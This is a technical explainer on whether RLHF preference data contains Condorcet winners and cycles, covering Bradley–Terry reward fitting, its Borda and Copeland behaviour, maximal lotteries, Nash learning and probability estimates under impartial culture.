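# Do real alignment datasets contain the Condorcet winners and other preference structure that RLHF needs?

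## Preference data and Condorcet winners

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Pretraining teaches a model little more than to continue text, so developers then use RLHF to make it behave as people want, an aim called alignment. RLHF combines many people's judgements into one score per response. When people disagree, that score is a collective decision as well as a measurement, and it may not match what majorities prefer.

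In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle: more than half of a group may prefer A to B, more than half B to C, and more than half C to A. An option that wins a majority against each alternative in a pairwise comparison is now called a Condorcet winner. Whether RLHF serves majorities well depends largely on whether the responses people compare include a Condorcet winner and whether majority preferences among them form cycles.

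### How RLHF works

The usual RLHF recipe has three steps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

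RLHF begins with comparisons. An annotator (a person who compares, ranks or rates model responses) reads a prompt and two or more responses, then marks which is best. Stiennon and colleagues showed annotators pairs of summaries and released 64,832 such comparisons. To gather comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at once. Ranking $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so ranking nine gives 36.

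The developers next fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a single score. It is typically a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next word. To get from comparisons to scores, the fit needs an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

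$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two responses to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$. $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, annotators split evenly. If one response scores 1 higher, annotators prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, 88% of the time.

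Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice the developers minimise the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\Big(1+\exp\big(-(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big)$$

in which $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, each entry $(x, y^+, y^-)$ records that some annotator preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$ on prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model. A comparison adds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the loss if the two scores are equal, almost nothing if the preferred response is far ahead, and a great deal if it is far behind. The formula has no place for the annotator's identity. Two people who disagree about a pair contribute two terms that push the scores in opposite directions, just as one wavering person would. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026),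 in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

Finally the developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. They look for the model $\pi$ that gives the largest value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_x(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

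Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which training began. The sum is the average score of the responses that $\pi$ generates for prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, here over prompts from a distribution $\rho$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case the two models' distributions over responses to $x$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from settling on a single way of responding and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The objective is still standard, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that the language model may otherwise exploit errors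 in the reward model.

The effect of a small difference in score depends on $\beta$. If training reaches the optimum, each response has a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If two responses are equally likely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring response gets 73% of their combined probability when $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 99% when $\beta = 0.02$. A small reward model error that changes the order of the scores can therefore determine almost all of the language model's behavior on that prompt.

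### Winners and cycles

For a given prompt and a finite set of responses to it, the preference profile is the collection of all annotators' preferences over those responses. Voting theorists usually assume that each annotator has a strict ranking, with no ties or cycles. The profile determines the majority relation, in which $y$ beats $y'$ when more than half of the annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. The definitions here ignore exact ties in the majority vote, which an odd number of annotators rules out.

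A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response head-to-head. There can be at most one, since two winners would have to beat each other. A Condorcet cycle is a loop of majority preferences, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Three annotators and three responses are enough to produce a cycle:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
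| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose annotator 1 ranks three responses A > B > C, annotator 2 ranks them B > C > A, and annotator 3 ranks them C > A > B. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every response loses to another by majority vote, so there is no Condorcet winner, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that the same cycle appears in a larger population made up of these three types of annotator whenever each type accounts for less than half.

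No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. Matching the majority for A over B requires $r(A) > r(B)$, and matching the majority for B over C requires $r(B) > r(C)$. Together these imply $r(A) > r(C)$, but two of the three annotators prefer C to A. In the Bradley–Terry model, predicting a two-thirds majority requires a score gap of $\log 2$, about 0.69, so predicting all three would require A to score $3 \log 2$, about 2.08, higher than itself.

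The fitting procedure returns scores without reporting the contradiction. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when A, B and C have the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, and training leaves the three responses in the same proportions as in the starting model. If the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the best fit scores A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, but only a third do, and a language model that follows these scores closely will mostly answer with A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* concludes from the same paradox that the fitted reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains, as well as on what people prefer.

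There can be a majority favourite even when some responses form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Each cell of the table shows the share of annotators who prefer the row response to the column response, with letters replacing the original symbols.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
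| A | – | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| B | 49% | – | 51% | 48% |
| C | 54% | 49% | – | 49% |
| D | 53% | 52% | 51% | – |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so these three form a cycle. D beats all three, so it is the Condorcet winner. The example does not depend on narrow margins. If we insert a response D into second place in each of the three earlier annotators' rankings, A, B and C still form a cycle, and D beats each of them two to one, even though no annotator ranks it first.

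The absence of cycles therefore guarantees a Condorcet winner, but a winner can exist even when some of the responses it beats form a cycle. If there were no Condorcet winner, every response would lose to some other response, so we could start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it. Because the set of responses is finite, we would eventually return to a response we had already visited, and the responses between the two visits would form a cycle.

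The difference matters for RLHF because some scoring errors are more harmful than others. In the four-response example, any scores must contradict at least one of the majorities among A, B and C (Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, only cycles make such a contradiction unavoidable). But scores can still put D on top, and a language model that concentrates on the highest-scoring response would then give D, which majorities prefer to every alternative. In the three-annotator example, no response is preferred by majorities to every alternative.

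When a profile has no Condorcet winner, voting theory can fall back on the Smith set. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the smallest nonempty group of responses whose members all beat every response outside the group. The Smith set is D alone in the four-response example and A, B and C in the three-annotator example.

### Population, labels and trained model

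All these definitions concern the preferences of a population, which are distinct from both the labels in a dataset and the behaviour of the trained model. Applying a finding about one of these three to another requires further argument.

InstructGPT shows how much preference labels can differ from the preferences of a population. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, chose them partly for their agreement with the researchers, and gave them written instructions. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons. They say the result reflects the preferences of this group, and their own because they wrote the instructions, rather than "human values". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues in welfare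 terms that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors implicitly applies some aggregation rule to them, and that the result is not society's preference.

One label per comparison also hides the population's preference structure. A strict ranking by one person always has a top response and never contains a cycle. If annotator 1 alone had labelled the three-response prompt, the dataset would show A beating everything, and scores could fit it without contradiction, even though the population of three has no winner. Sparse labels can also show a cycle that the population doesn't have. If 60% of a population prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, then A is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. But if each pair gets a single label from a different, randomly drawn person, the three labels will form a cycle 24% of the time.

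*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts the standard setting of voting theory, where fixed voters rank a fixed list of candidates, with RLHF, where each annotator sees a few responses out of an endless supply and nothing ensures that any two annotators see the same ones. A Condorcet winner in RLHF is therefore a winner only among particular responses, and it may lose to the next response sampled from the language model.

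The trained model is a less direct guide to annotators' preferences than the data, because the reward model must extrapolate to prompts and responses that no annotator has seen, and optimisation then acts on its scores. The model may not choose the Condorcet winner even when the population has a clear one. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five simulated annotators ranked response B first, but RLHF put almost all of the probability on a different response, R. Liu and colleagues note that in real training, annotators typically rank only a few responses and developers stop before training converges, so a model tends to collapse only partially onto a single response. A model that always gives one answer is therefore poor evidence that a majority prefers that answer, and varied answers are poor evidence of a cycle.

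Two questions remain. When many people compare the same responses to the same prompt, how often does one response beat each of the others by majority vote, and how often do the majority preferences form a cycle? And do published feedback datasets contain enough judgements of the same pairs to answer this?

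## What RLHF needs from the preferences it is trained on

A reward model can agree with majorities in several senses. At the least, it should give the Condorcet winner the highest score whenever there is one. Voting theorists call a method that always does this "Condorcet consistent". That would be enough for a language model that only produced its top-scoring response. But training with a KL penalty uses all the scores, so it also matters whether $y$ scores above $y'$ whenever a majority prefers $y$ to $y'$. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this "pairwise majority consistency" and requires it only where the majority relation is a ranking, since no scores can reproduce a cycle. One can also ask that the result not depend on which pairs the annotators compared, or how often.

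### From Bradley–Terry to a Condorcet winner

RLHF meets more or fewer of these demands depending on the preference profile. Four conditions matter here, each weaker than the one before. We again ignore exact ties.

The strongest condition is that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, so that some set of scores gives the true share of annotators who prefer one response to the other in every pair. The next strongest is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if at least half of the annotators prefer A to B, then A does at least as well as B against every third response C. The Bradley–Terry model implies this because if at least half prefer A to B, then $r(A) \ge r(B)$, so $r(A) - r(C) \ge r(B) - r(C)$. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, $P(A \succ C) \ge P(B \succ C)$.

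Preferences can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity without fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. These preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 1.5 for A over B and 1.5 for B over C give odds of 2.25 for A over C, or a 69% share. The model therefore cannot produce 60% on all three pairs, whatever scores it assigns.

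Strong stochastic transitivity in turn rules out cycles. If A beats B and B beats C, then A is preferred to C at least as often as B is, which is more than half the time, so A beats C. Repeating this step along a longer chain shows that the first response beats the last, so the last cannot beat the first and complete a cycle.

A profile without cycles can still violate strong stochastic transitivity. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example in which five people rank three colours.

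| Number of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | red | green | blue |
| 3 | blue | red | green |

Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, and red beats green by five to zero. Blue is therefore the Condorcet winner, and there is no cycle. But these preferences violate strong stochastic transitivity. Since a majority prefers blue to red, blue would have to do at least as well against green as red does, and it gets only three of the five votes against green, while red gets all five.

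The weakest condition is that a Condorcet winner exists. Preferences without cycles always have one, but preferences with cycles can have one too, as in the earlier example where D beats three responses that form a cycle. The table lists the four conditions and what each one gives RLHF, and the rest of the section derives these results.

| Condition | What follows for reward models | Profile that meets it but fails the condition above |
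|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | The fit finds the majority order from any comparisons that link all the responses | – |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | The fit finds the majority order if annotators compare all pairs equally often | 60% majorities for A over B, B over C and A over C |
| No cycle | Some scores reproduce the majority order, but the fit may miss them | The colour example |
| Condorcet winner | Some scores put the winner on top, but the fit may miss them | D beating a cycle of A, B and C |

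### The fitted scores rank responses by Borda score

What does the Bradley–Terry fit do when the Bradley–Terry model is false? There is an exact answer in an idealised case. Fix one prompt, assume that we know the true share of annotators on every pair, and let every response have its own score, free of all the others. Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the developers draw the two responses in each comparison. The Borda score of a response is the average share of annotators who prefer it to a response drawn from $\mu$:

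$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

A comparison of a response with itself counts as one half. The logistic loss for this prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that its minimiser puts the responses in the order of their Borda scores. Differentiating with respect to the score of one response gives

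$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)}=\mu(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response that the sampling can produce, so

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average win rate that the scores predict for $y$. It depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and strictly increases with $r(y)$. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The fit matches every response's average win rate, but it doesn't necessarily match the majority preference between each pair of responses. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later restated the result for RLHF.

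In the colour example, red gets five votes against green and two against blue, for a total of 7. Blue gets three against each rival, for a total of 6. Green gets two against blue and none against red, for a total of 2. The reward model therefore scores red highest, although blue beats both other colours and is the first choice of three of the five annotators.

If the three colours are sampled equally, solving the equations for this profile puts red about 0.30 above blue and 1.55 above green. The model then predicts that 58% of annotators prefer red to blue, when only 40% do, and that 82% prefer red to green, when all of them do. The fit is a compromise between the two pairs, because the model cannot reach 100% for red over green while leaving blue on top. If red and blue are equally likely under the starting model, then with a KL weight of $\beta = 0.1$ the gap of 0.30 gives red about 95%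 of their combined probability.

Blue would also have had the highest Borda score if more than two-thirds of the annotators had ranked it first and the rankings had still been of the same two types. The required share rises with the number of responses. Suppose some annotators rank response A first and response B second, while the rest rank B first and A last. With $n$ responses, A has a higher Borda score than B only if more than $(n-1)/n$ of the annotators rank A first. With nine responses, the most that annotators ranked at once for InstructGPT, that threshold is 89%.

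A Condorcet winner is thus not enough for RLHF, and neither is the absence of cycles, since the colour example has none. Strong stochastic transitivity is enough. Suppose A beats B, and write out the difference between their Borda scores:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(A)-\mathrm{Borda}(B)=\sum_{C\ne A,B}\mu(C)\big[P(A\succ C)-P(B\succ C)\big]+\big(\mu(A)+\mu(B)\big)\big[P(A\succ B)-\tfrac12\big]$$

Strong stochastic transitivity makes every term of the sum zero or positive, and the last term is positive because A beats B, so A has the higher score. The same argument applies to every pair, so the fitted scores follow the entire majority relation and don't only identify its top. Strong stochastic transitivity is sufficient for this but not necessary. In the colour example with a 70% majority for blue, it still fails, but the fit ranks the colours correctly.

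The same formula shows that when strong stochastic transitivity fails, the ranking can depend on which responses are sampled. In the colour example, red scores above blue exactly when green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. If the developers leave green out, blue scores highest, which matches the result of a direct vote between red and blue. If they include green as one response among three, red scores highest, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue and nobody prefers green to red. *Jackpot!* treats this as a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the choice between two options should not depend on a third.

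Language models can easily produce such shifts by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that the responses sampled for one prompt often include many paraphrases of the same answer, and that the number of paraphrases depends on the sampling process as much as on anyone's preferences. If the model often rephrased green, the paraphrases could push green's share past one fifth and give red the top score. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, propose a loss that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, so that adding a near-duplicate barely changes the scores. The scores then depend on how the developer chooses to measure similarity between texts.

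### When some reward function would do

The colour example leaves open whether any scores could have represented those five people. Liu and colleagues answer this question in general. They say that a reward function captures a preference profile if $r(y) > r(y')$ whenever a majority prefers $y$ to $y'$, even if the gaps don't match the size of the majorities. They prove that, for three or more responses and no ties, such a function exists if and only if the majority relation has no cycle.

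If the preferences contain a cycle, no scores can place every response above those it beats, because each response in the cycle would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, there is a Condorcet winner, which gets the highest score. The remaining responses also have no cycle among them, so one of them beats all the rest and gets the next highest score. Repeating this until no response is left gives every response a higher score than all those it beats.

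In the colour example, scores of 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green respect every majority. The Bradley–Terry fit does not choose such scores, because its loss also depends on how closely the scores match the size of each majority. Liu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that reward-based methods cannot fully align a model with people whose majorities run in cycles. The colour example shows that the absence of cycles is not enough in practice, at least when annotators label each pair many times.

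Liu and colleagues prove that any profile with a cycle has a cycle of three responses, so we can look for cycles by checking only triples. To see why, suppose A beats B and B beats C in a cycle of four or more responses. If C beats A, these three already form a cycle. If A beats C, we can remove B and get a shorter cycle, to which the same step applies.

Cycles also interfere with scores less than the theorem might suggest. Liu and colleagues also show that the responses can always be divided, in exactly one way, into an ordered series of groups. Each group is either a single response or a cycle, and every member of an earlier group beats every member of a later one. Scores can match the order between groups, so contradictions arise only within a group. The first group is the Smith set, so a Condorcet winner can still get the top score when there are cycles among the responses below it.

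### What changes with one label per pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF produces models that people like even though, in theory, it violates most of the standards that voting theorists set for a voting rule. They argue that the theory assumes many annotators for each pair of responses to a prompt, whereas developers usually pay for one. They therefore assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair, possibly a different person each time, and they allow the labels to form cycles. Under these assumptions, they prove that the Bradley–Terry fit is both Condorcet consistent and pairwise majority consistent.

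The proof uses the Borda result. If each pair has one label, the recorded share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$ is either 0 or 1, so adding up these shares for one response counts its wins. This count is the response's Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority, where each majority here is a single annotator. Among $n$ responses, one that wins every recorded comparison scores $n-1$. Every other response has lost at least once, so it scores at most $n-2$.

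The derivation has a small gap. It sets the derivative of the loss to zero, but no finite scores achieve this when one response wins all its comparisons, because raising that response's score always lowers the loss further. The conclusion still holds, because adding a slight penalty on large scores gives the loss a finite minimum, where the scores rank the responses in the same order as their Copeland scores.

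A more serious difficulty is that the theorem guarantees only that the fit finds the winner in the recorded labels, which may not be the winner in the population. Suppose three people, drawn at random from the population of the colour example, each label a different one of the three pairs. Blue, the population's winner, wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Red always beats green and beats blue 40% of the time, so red is the recorded winner in 40% of cases. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and the fit scores all three colours equally. The reward model finds the recorded winner whenever there is one, but that winner is red slightly more often than blue.

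The assumption also allows one person to label every pair, as when an annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt at once. The recorded winner is then that person's first choice, which in the colour example is blue with probability 60% and red with probability 40%.

Real reward models can't score each response independently, because they share parameters across thousands of prompts. When people who disagree label similar prompts, a model cannot fit each label separately, and its scores tend towards an average of the labels. To that extent, the fit moves back towards the Borda ranking, even though no pair has more than one label. The theorem is therefore a weaker explanation of RLHF's success than it first appears. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majorities largely incidental, a by-product of tight budgets.

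They also propose a remedy for developers who can have several annotators label each pair. The developer takes a majority vote on each pair and enters only the outcome into the loss. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by their Copeland scores in the annotator group. In the colour example, blue scores 2, red 1 and green 0, so the fit returns the majority order. Xiao and colleagues prove that this method is Condorcet consistent and pairwise majority consistent for any profile of complete rankings. Halpern and colleagues observe that many prominent projects already take majority votes on labels, though usually because they regard the minority's labels as noise.

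Majority voting has its own drawbacks. It discards the size of the majority, so a 51% preference counts as much as a unanimous one. In a simple cycle of three options, each option wins once, so the vote can't choose between them. The result also depends on who is sampled. If a new random group of five people votes on each colour pair, blue wins both of its contests only 47% of the time. If the same five people vote on all the pairs, blue wins both 68% of the time, because in this population everybody who prefers blue to red also prefers blue to green.

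### Missing comparisons and restricted rewards

All these results assume that every pair gets its proper share of comparisons. In practice, annotators never compare some pairs. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia showed in 2020 that a Bradley–Terry fit can contradict the majority order. According to Xiao and colleagues, the 2020 counterexample relies on annotators comparing some pairs more often than others.

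This can happen even when preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. In the profile below, each cell shows the share of annotators who prefer the row response to the column response.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| B | 40% | – | 60% | 90% |
| C | 40% | 40% | – | 60% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 40% | – |

The profile satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and A is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the dataset contains many comparisons of A with C, C with D, and B with D, but none of the other three pairs. The fit can match all three recorded shares exactly. It puts A 0.41 above C and C 0.41 above D, so A is 0.81 above D. It puts B 2.20 above D, because B wins that comparison 90% of the time. B is therefore 1.39 above A, and the reward model predicts that 80% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

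A would also have beaten D 90% of the time, but no labeler compared them. The fit instead infers the score gap between A and D by adding the gaps from A to C and from C to D, which is correct only if the Bradley–Terry model holds. If it does hold, any set of comparisons that links all the responses leads to the same scores, given enough labels. None of the weaker conditions guarantees this.

The reward model's limited flexibility is a further source of error. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that score each response with a weighted sum of a fixed list of numerical features. A developer gets roughly this kind of model by freezing a pretrained language model and training only the final layer. The paper notes that such a linear reward cannot implement the Borda rule, which satisfies unanimity, meaning that if every annotator prefers one response to another,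 the first ranks higher. As Halpern and colleagues present the paper's main theorem, there are features and populations for which every annotator prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ but the fitted reward ranks $y^-$ higher. This holds for the logistic loss and a wide family of others, even if every annotator labels every pair.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model scores a response by multiplying its word count by a learned constant, and that every annotator ranks a 300-word response first, a 100-word response second and a 110-word response third. Two of the three pairwise comparisons favour the longer response, and both involve a large difference in length. Training therefore makes the constant positive, and the model ranks the 110-word response above the 100-word one, against every annotator's preference. The 10-word difference is too small for that preference to outweigh the other two comparisons.

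These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often such reversals happen in a large reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the features along with the final layer, which makes the linear case a simplification. They also report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure to richer classes of reward. According to Xiao and colleagues, majority voting on the labels makes a linear reward pairwise majority consistent, but unanimity can still fail.

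### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another response to these problems is to give up the single score. For two responses to one prompt, define the majority margin

$$M(y,y')=P(y\succ y')-P(y'\succ y)$$

A 60% majority has a margin of 0.2, for instance. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p$ over the responses such that, for every other distribution $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim q}\big[M(y,y')\big]\ge 0$$

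If we draw one response from $p$ and another from $q$ and hold a vote between them, the response from $p$ gets at least as many votes on average. This makes $p$ an optimal strategy in a two-player game where each player picks a response and receives its vote margin over the other player's response. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists when the set of responses is finite.

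If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. The winner has a positive margin over every other response, so always choosing it never loses on average. Any lottery that gives some probability to other responses has a negative expected margin against the winner, so it cannot be maximal. In the colour example, the maximal lottery always returns blue, whether or not green is an option.

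If there is no Condorcet winner, always choosing one response cannot be optimal, because some other response beats it. The lottery must therefore mix responses, and Liu and colleagues find that without ties it must mix at least three. In the symmetric cycle, where each of three annotators ranks a different response first, each response gets probability one third.

The probabilities are less obvious when the margins in a cycle are unequal. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by three to two, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by four to one. The maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so B gets 60% and A and C get 20% each. The Borda counts are 6 for C, 5 for B and 4 for A, and a standard reward model would rank C first. The lottery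 favours B because B beats C, whose high Borda count comes from its large margin over A.

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, carries this idea over to language models. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. Since it gives no response a score of its own, it can represent cycles. The developer then trains a language model $\pi$ to do as well as possible against its most effective opponent $\pi'$:

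$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. With one prompt, a finite set of responses and no KL penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery. In practice, the opponent is typically an earlier or current version of the same model, training includes KL penalties, and the result only approximates the maximal lottery.

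Nash learning thus requires much less structure in the preferences than RLHF does. If a Condorcet winner exists, the exact solution finds it, even if strong stochastic transitivity fails and the other responses form cycles. But the preference model has a harder task, because it has to predict the vote between pairs of responses that no annotator compared. A wrong prediction can create a false Condorcet winner or a false cycle. Paraphrases can also still cause problems. Halpern and colleagues report that adding an exact copy of a response leaves a maximal lottery unchanged in substance, but that adding a near-copy can shift it, however close the copy is.

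### Is the Condorcet winner the right target?

The premise so far has been that a model should give the Condorcet winner, but the colour example can equally support the opposite view. Blue is the last choice of two people out of five, while red is nobody's last choice and everyone prefers it to green. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring breadth of acceptance, meaning that it picks a response no group strongly objects to over one that a narrow majority supports and others firmly oppose. They also give the classic complaint that such a rule rewards blandness.

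Which colour is better for these people depends on how strong their preferences are. Suppose the three who prefer blue value it at 1 and red at 0.9, while the other two value red at 1 and blue at 0. Red then has an average value of 0.94 and blue 0.6. If the three instead value red at 0.1 and the other two value blue at 0.9, with the other values unchanged, red averages 0.46 and blue 0.96. The rankings and pairwise majorities are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat them the same way.

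That counts against Borda as much as against Condorcet, and the available theory offers little support for Borda. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person assigns a value to every response and compares pairs according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value across people to the average the method achieves. Let values lie between 0 and 1, and let $\eta$ measure how reliably people choose the response they value more. For large $\eta$, Nash learning has a distortion of about $\eta/2$, and no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee less. RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\eta$, even with no KL penalty. If the model may move only a limited distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$ or without bound,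 depending on which pairs the annotators compare.

So the method that returns the Condorcet winner also has the better guarantee for average welfare. However, the guarantee covers only the worst case, not the typical prompt. With the first set of values above, RLHF would give red and Nash learning would give blue, and red is the better answer by a wide margin. There is still a reason to prefer the Borda ranking if majorities on divisive prompts usually hold mild preferences and minorities hold strong ones, but that is an empirical question that pairwise comparisons do not test.

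Xiao and colleagues raise a different objection, based on fairness. If three people prefer one response and two prefer another, a model that always gives the first ignores the other two. They suggest that it should give the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%. Maximal lotteries don't do this, because they give a Condorcet winner all the probability whenever one exists, however slim its majorities. But a single distribution can match the split on every pair only if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, so this goal places the strictest requirement on the preferences.

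In most RLHF projects, nobody weighs these aims against one another. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training objectives for reward models amount to particular voting rules, most notably Borda, even when the designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences. Choosing deliberately would also require richer data. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. They cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish such cases under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, and other work that infers the strength of a preference from how long people take to decide.

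## Estimates from probability models and elections

Simple probability models suggest that groups often lack a Condorcet winner, but surveys of voters almost always find one. Liu and colleagues extend the models to RLHF and conclude that reward models will very probably fail to represent people's preferences. That conclusion depends on how rankings arise and on the number of people judging and responses being judged.

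### Impartial culture

The standard starting point is impartial culture, in which every annotator independently draws a ranking and all rankings are equally likely. Three responses have six possible rankings, so three annotators can produce 6³ = 216 profiles. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires at least two votes in each contest, or six in total. A ranking can include at most two of these three preferences, so each annotator must hold exactly two, and each must lack a different one. The three annotators must therefore hold the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, which can be assigned to them in six ways. The reverse cycle accounts for another six profiles, so 12 of the 216 are cyclic, or 5.6%. With five annotators, the figure is 540 of 7,776, or 6.9%.

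We can also find the limit for very many annotators. Score each annotator +1 if they rank A above B and −1 otherwise, and do the same for A and C. The two scores agree when A is first or last of the three and differ when A is in the middle. These three positions are equally likely, so the scores have a correlation of 1/3. With many annotators, the two totals behave like Gaussian variables with that correlation, and both are positive with probability

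$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi}\approx 0.304$$

This is the chance that A beats both rivals. Any of the three responses could be the winner, so the probability that a winner exists is 0.912, and the probability of a cycle is 0.088.

The same reasoning covers $n$ responses. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) expresses the limit as an integral over $n-1$ correlated Gaussian variables, which reduces to

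$$P(\text{winner})=n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(Z/\sqrt2)^{\,n-1}\big]$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function.

For three annotators there is an exact formula too. Imagine that each annotator gives every response a random position between 0 (best) and 1 (worst), then sorts. If a response has positions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, a rival beats it when at least two annotators place the rival higher. The chance that none of the $n-1$ rivals does so, averaged over the positions and multiplied by the $n$ possible winners, is

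$$P(\text{winner})=n\int_{[0,1]^3}\big(1-u_1u_2-u_1u_3-u_2u_3+2u_1u_2u_3\big)^{n-1}\,du$$

Evaluating the two formulas gives the chance that there is no Condorcet winner:

| Responses | Three annotators | Very many annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 9 | 29.9% | 45.5% |
| 20 | 48% | 68% |
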